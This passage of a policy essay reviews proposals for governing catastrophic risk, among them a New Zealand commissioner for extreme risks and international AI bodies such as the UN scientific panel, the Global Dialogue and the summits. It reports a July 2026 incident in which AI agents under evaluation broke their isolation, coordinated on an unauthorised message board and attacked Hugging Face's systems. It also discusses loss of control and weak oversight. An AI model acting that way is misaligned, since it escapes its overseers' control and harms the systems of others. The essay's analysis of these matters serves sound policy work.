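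But the panel concerns the one existential risk that the UN was already discussing. In their 2020 map of international governance, Kemp and Rhodes found dense clusters of agreements on nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, and chemical and biological weapons, but mostly gaps on AI, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions. Boyd and Wilson had named all three of those that year as needing UN action, and the map is good independent support for their choice.

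In their map, Kemp and Rhodes also doubted that the agreements worked well even where there were many, often because nobody enforces them. This is a difficulty for Boyd and Wilson, because a neglected risk might attract a treaty and remain just as dangerous. They could fairly reply that a weak agreement at least gives governments something to strengthen. Kemp and Rhodes recommended treaties with tougher terms that take effect when a danger passes an agreed threshold. States might accept such terms more readily while the threshold still seems far away.

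### A commissioner for New Zealand

Two months after Guterres's report, Boyd and Wilson published their own design for a national body in New Zealand to govern extreme risks, a term they used for both global catastrophic and existential risks. They began with seven problems that they thought any such body must overcome, and included a feature in the design to address each one.

| Problem | Feature needed | How it shows in practice |
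|---|---|---|
| Short-term thinking and failures of imagination | Anticipatory | New Zealand's pandemic plans covered influenza but not coronaviruses |
| Each department understands only its own risks | Central | Nobody compares risks across the whole of government |
| Protection that everyone shares gets too little investment | Coordinating | Most extreme risks have no coordinated global response |
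| Elections reward quick results | Apolitical | Officials assess risks inside the prime minister's department |
| Assessments happen behind closed doors | Transparent | The national risk register is secret |
| Institutions defend their existing methods | Adaptive | Technology changes faster than the rules for handling it |
| Nobody is responsible for risks that cross departments | Accountable | Future people may suffer most but have no voice |

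The body's first job would be to find risks, including those that government creates, and rank them by the expected harm per year that action could avoid. As an invented example, suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance each year of killing 50,000 New Zealanders. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year, and if better preparation would halve it, the avoidable harm is 250 deaths a year. Floods that kill five people every year would rank far below the pandemic, even though they would be in the news more often.

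The body would also build expertise, support better decisions across government, consult the public and test emergency plans against disasters well beyond the historical record. Abroad, it would press for cooperation on extreme risks, work with Australia on large projects and support research into why countries fail to act together. It would also criticise dangerous behaviour by other countries; Boyd and Wilson's example was reckless Covid-19 policy.

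Boyd and Wilson compared eight bodies that could do this work and preferred a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, modelled on New Zealand's commissioner for the environment and perhaps working with a select committee of MPs. The existing risk team in the prime minister's department is close to power, but it is secretive and could be used politically. A ministry for the future would answer to a minister. As the government's chief science adviser, Peter Gluckman had published a series of reports on risk, but the series ended when his term finished and the government changed. He favoured giving oversight to the auditor-general, who is independent of government. Boyd and Wilson feared that extreme risk would then be a small part of a large job.

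A commissioner could be independent and have a legal duty to report in public. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that a government can ignore a commissioner's advice, as it sometimes does with the environment commissioner's. They wanted funding guaranteed by law and a select committee to keep pressing the government, but neither could force it to act.

Boyd and Wilson, writing for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, presented the proposal as the sort of institution the UN was recommending. This slightly overstated the similarity, because Guterres had invited countries to consider commissioners for future generations, and such a commissioner may spend little time on catastrophes, as Boyd and Wilson had found in Wales.

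### Whose values the commissioner would apply

The demand for an apolitical body raises a harder problem. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the usual concept of existential risk depends on a particular view of humanity's potential. Someone who thinks our potential lies in settling the galaxy will count a stable, modest future on Earth as a catastrophe, but most people would not. They also warned that harmful measures such as mass surveillance can seem justified when the stakes appear almost infinite.

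Some of Boyd and Wilson's article is open to this charge. One moral consideration that they said "transcends politics" is the value of intelligent life, which may be immense if it exists only on Earth. But how much weight to give it against hospitals or schools is a political question. They also wanted everyone affected, including future generations, to agree on what risk is acceptable, but nobody can consult people who do not exist yet, so someone alive now would have to speak for them.

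Boyd and Wilson's best defence is that the practical case does not need any of this. Their 2018 calculation justified spending billions of dollars on the basis of the lives of New Zealanders already alive. They also wanted the commissioner's work to be public, and again suggested consulting people about what they value. These measures address much of the worry about unrepresentative values, provided Parliament decides what to do with the commissioner's advice. They do less to address the worry about harmful responses, because a frightened public might also vote for surveillance.

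### Preparing to be cut off

By November 2025 New Zealand still had no commissioner. That August, officials had published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson praised it for favouring preparation over repeated rebuilding, but objected that it focused on familiar local hazards and left out nuclear war and most other global catastrophes. Other governments had gone further. The United Kingdom publishes its risk register, and the United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022.

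In 2020 Boyd and Wilson had wanted states to act together at the UN, but now they were mostly concerned with how New Zealand would cope if such efforts failed. They argued that most global catastrophes would hurt the country in the same way, by stopping trade. After a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, New Zealand might escape the bombs but run out of fuel for its farm machinery while a colder climate reduced its harvests. A large volcanic eruption or a severe pandemic abroad could also cut off supplies.

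So they recommended measures that would help whatever caused the catastrophe. New Zealand could make biofuel from its own crops, plan its food supply for a nuclear or volcanic winter, and keep backup systems for communications and for shipping between its islands. Parliament could define basic needs in law and require the government to provide for them during a catastrophe. The government could borrow to pay for this, so that later generations, who would also benefit, would share the cost.

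This approach avoids much of the argument over probabilities, since a country can prepare for a long break in trade without knowing what would cause it. It also doesn't require agreement from other governments. But it only helps with disasters that New Zealand could survive. A store of biofuel would be no use against an AI system or an engineered pathogen capable of killing everyone, and preventing those still depends on what other countries do.

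The public seems willing to support reform. In Boyd and Wilson's 2025 survey with Kerr, between 56% and 63% of New Zealanders backed changes to the country's institutions for managing global catastrophic risk, with majorities across the political spectrum. Supporting a new institution in a survey is easier than giving up other spending for it, but the result still weakens one excuse for inaction, officials' reluctance to frighten people. Boyd and Wilson thought the government must overcome that reluctance if citizens were to have a say in how much to spend.

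## International bodies for AI from 2023 to December 2026

Boyd and Wilson did not specify what action on AI they wanted from the UN. One way to judge what has happened since is to ask who does the jobs for AI that somebody already does for asteroids or nuclear weapons. Somebody has to assess the danger, bring governments together, set rules and keep communication open in a crisis.

As recently as May 2024, no institution was clearly responsible for judging the gravest risks from AI. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) contrasted this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers' warnings about the cold. Everyone knew that judging the risk was the managers' job, even though they did it badly. Price wrote that the institutions to do this job for AI did not yet exist.

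### Assessment

Two international groups of scientists now assess AI, and the older one is outside the UN. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The latest is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), for which 29 countries, the UN, the European Union (EU) and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and the governments had no say over the content.

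It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and that some think it could end in human extinction. According to its February assessment, AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities but did not yet have enough of them.

The UN started at about the same time but moved more slowly. In October 2023 Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The report recommended seven measures: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the Secretariat. It has no section on extinction. The advisory body considered an international agency for AI but did not recommend one yet.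 It thought governments might need a body with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

Governments accepted the scientific panel and the dialogue that same month, and the General Assembly created both without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. They review existing research and publish a report each year, plus briefs on particular subjects. Their reports can inform policy but can't prescribe it. The terms don't entitle them to test a company's models or demand its records.

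The Assembly also barred the Panel from military matters. This excludes much of what worried Boyd and Wilson in February 2020, when their list of dangers included autonomous weapons and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons. Governments discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere at the UN, and Guterres has called for a treaty on them, but the Panel's scientists cannot advise on the subject.

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Much of the preliminary report concerns AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. It also found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey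 instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. It warned of "catastrophic outcomes" but did not discuss extinction. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".

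Bengio leads both assessments, and the Panel relies on the Safety Report for several of its findings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate teams would be.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first brief on 21 September. In the Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named the three conditions that researchers had long warned about and that had now occurred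 together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

The brief defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does, as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they could regain control later. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Wiener reasoned similarly about rare catastrophes.

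Four days later, Ahmed (2026) called the Panel's independence into question, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that it has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it gave the Panel no new money and encouraged companies and foundations to contribute. Donors' money gives a government that dislikes a finding an easy reason to dismiss it. The money does not make the findings wrong, however, and an investor in OpenAI would be unlikely to want a warning about OpenAI's agents.

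### Coordination

The Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance both originate in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding annex to the Pact for the Future. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to every UN member and to companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, described it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, but 163 national delegations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

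The governments made no binding commitments there. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the points on which opinions seemed to be converging, such as human rights, child protection and help for countries that lack computing power and skills.

The consultations beforehand may explain this emphasis. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Boyd and Wilson had asked member states to press the UN on dangers to humanity, but most member states have no leading AI company and worry more about missing the benefits. That is a reasonable priority for a country with few computers and unreliable electricity, but with such priorities, a forum where every state has an equal voice will not automatically focus on extinction.

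The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which would go further than a summary. It is the last session the General Assembly has authorised. Any renewal would come with the Assembly's review of the Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

The United States opposes UN oversight of AI. It did not call for a vote when the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in 2025, but it requested one on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay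 joining the United States. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. But the United States has not boycotted the process. Two Americans sit on the Panel, and a White House adviser spoke in Geneva, mainly about economic growth and the adoption of AI.

The summits that began at Bletchley Park have moved away from catastrophic risk. At the first, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and ten countries and the EU backed a network of government AI safety institutes. China did not sign the governments' statements. The summits in Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026 were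 much larger, but the organisers dropped "safety" from the titles and concentrated on other themes. In *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, Gerundino, Mao and colleagues (2026) described the network of institutes as "hardly operational".

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have each been gathering a group of countries. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai.

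### Rules and crisis contact

The only international treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 to governments inside and outside Europe, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Only states that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies. The convention could help against surveillance or the erosion of democracy, both of which Boyd and Wilson had listed, but its drafters did not write it to prevent extinction.

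EU law is stricter, though it covers only companies that offer their models in the EU. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

The United States and China have so far made only statements of intent to each other about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI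 "always under human control". The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The incident channel may still be the most useful of these steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because a misunderstanding could have killed millions, even though they trusted each other very little. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid from an American data centre, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it. The channel would help only if both governments agreed on what counts as an incident and had someone ready to answer.

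The United Kingdom wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. But its members work by consensus and their declarations are not binding, and in December 2026 the Compact is only a proposal.

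### An AI incident in the asteroid system

AI has partial counterparts for the early steps of the asteroid system and none for the later ones.

| Step | Asteroids | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Observatories share their sightings | Companies hold most of the evidence, and some let governments test their models |
| Warning | The network warns at a 1% chance of impact | Companies set their own danger thresholds, and the EU has one based on computing power |
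| Joint planning | Space agencies meet to compare options | No international body does this |
| A tested remedy | NASA has changed an asteroid's orbit | Nobody has a reliable method |

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the gaps matter. OpenAI held the fullest records of what the agents did, and American law did not require the company to let anyone check for dangerous behaviour beforehand. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the order creating the framework does not mention testing.

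No worldwide rule set the point at which OpenAI or the American government had to warn other countries. The nearest equivalent is the EU's rule that a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when the computing used to train a model passes 10^25 operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run rather than how dangerous the model is. The companies' own thresholds are closer to measuring danger because they depend on what a model can do, but the Panel noted that no outside body verifies them.

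The space agencies met within days of the warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 to discuss what they might do. After the break-in, the Panel took about two months to publish a brief, which is fast for the UN. The brief is useful, but it covers something that had already happened. No group of governments is responsible for deciding in advance how to shut down agents that have spread across several countries, who would give the order or which companies would carry it out. Such planning could begin now, since it needs neither a treaty nor agreement on the probability of disaster. Carrying out the plan would be much harder. The Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI do not yet exist, so even a well-prepared group might have no way to shut the agents down.

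### The UN or a smaller group

The main argument for a smaller group is that AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. According to the Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Organisations in those countries produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the danger, even if none of the other 191 UN members joined.

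The UN took 21 months after the Global Digital Compact to set up the Panel and get its preliminary report. The Panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have become between 8 and 38 times longer over those 21 months.

Supporters of the UN can answer that everyone would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe, not only the countries that caused it. Yet the Panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. These countries have little reason to respect rules that two rivals made without them, and they may one day host the data centres of a company trying to avoid those rules. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead. The Panel was more cautious, calling a UN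 platform for talks between governments, scientists and developers "one promising option", to complement the summits and other meetings.

Small groups can move quickly, but they have also been less dependable than their supporters suggest, because one change of government can stop them. The network of safety institutes declined even though it had only a few members, nearly all of them friendly and technically able. Gerundino and colleagues blame geopolitics and changes of priority in Washington and London. In June 2025 the American government reorganised its institute and removed safety from its mandate.

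Gerundino and colleagues think neither summits nor the UN will provide protection in time. They propose an international network of laboratories and research groups, led by scientists and independent of governments. Its members would do joint research on AI safety, build tools and draft technical standards. The network could start with one or two projects, such as a shared index of AI's abilities and risks. They intend it to complement multilateral work and to submit its drafts to official standards bodies for review and possible adoption.

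Their main precedent is the Human Genome Project, in which 20 institutes in six countries agreed to publish new DNA sequences within 24 hours. They kept to this even though a private company was racing them and wanted to sell the data. But the institutes could sequence DNA themselves, while independent scientists cannot afford to build the most advanced AI models and would need the companies' permission to study them properly. Another of the paper's examples, the global weather observing system, which operates through a UN agency, may be a better model for permanent monitoring.

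The paper proposes to overcome the companies' reluctance by making the tools free, good and cheap to use, so that developers adopt them out of self-interest. This could well work for a better test or a monitoring program, but not if safety required a company to delay or abandon a profitable model. No free tool makes up for losing the lead, and only governments can require a company to give it up.

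The plan by Gerundino and colleagues has at least one downside, though they say they can see none. Governments might treat a new body as a reason to do less themselves, a risk the Global Priorities Project recognised in its own proposal for a UN office. The risk seems worth taking, since the research is necessary whoever makes the rules. Gerundino and colleagues suggest that some of the money could come from countries that want influence over the most advanced AI but do not compete to build it, a description that fits New Zealand.
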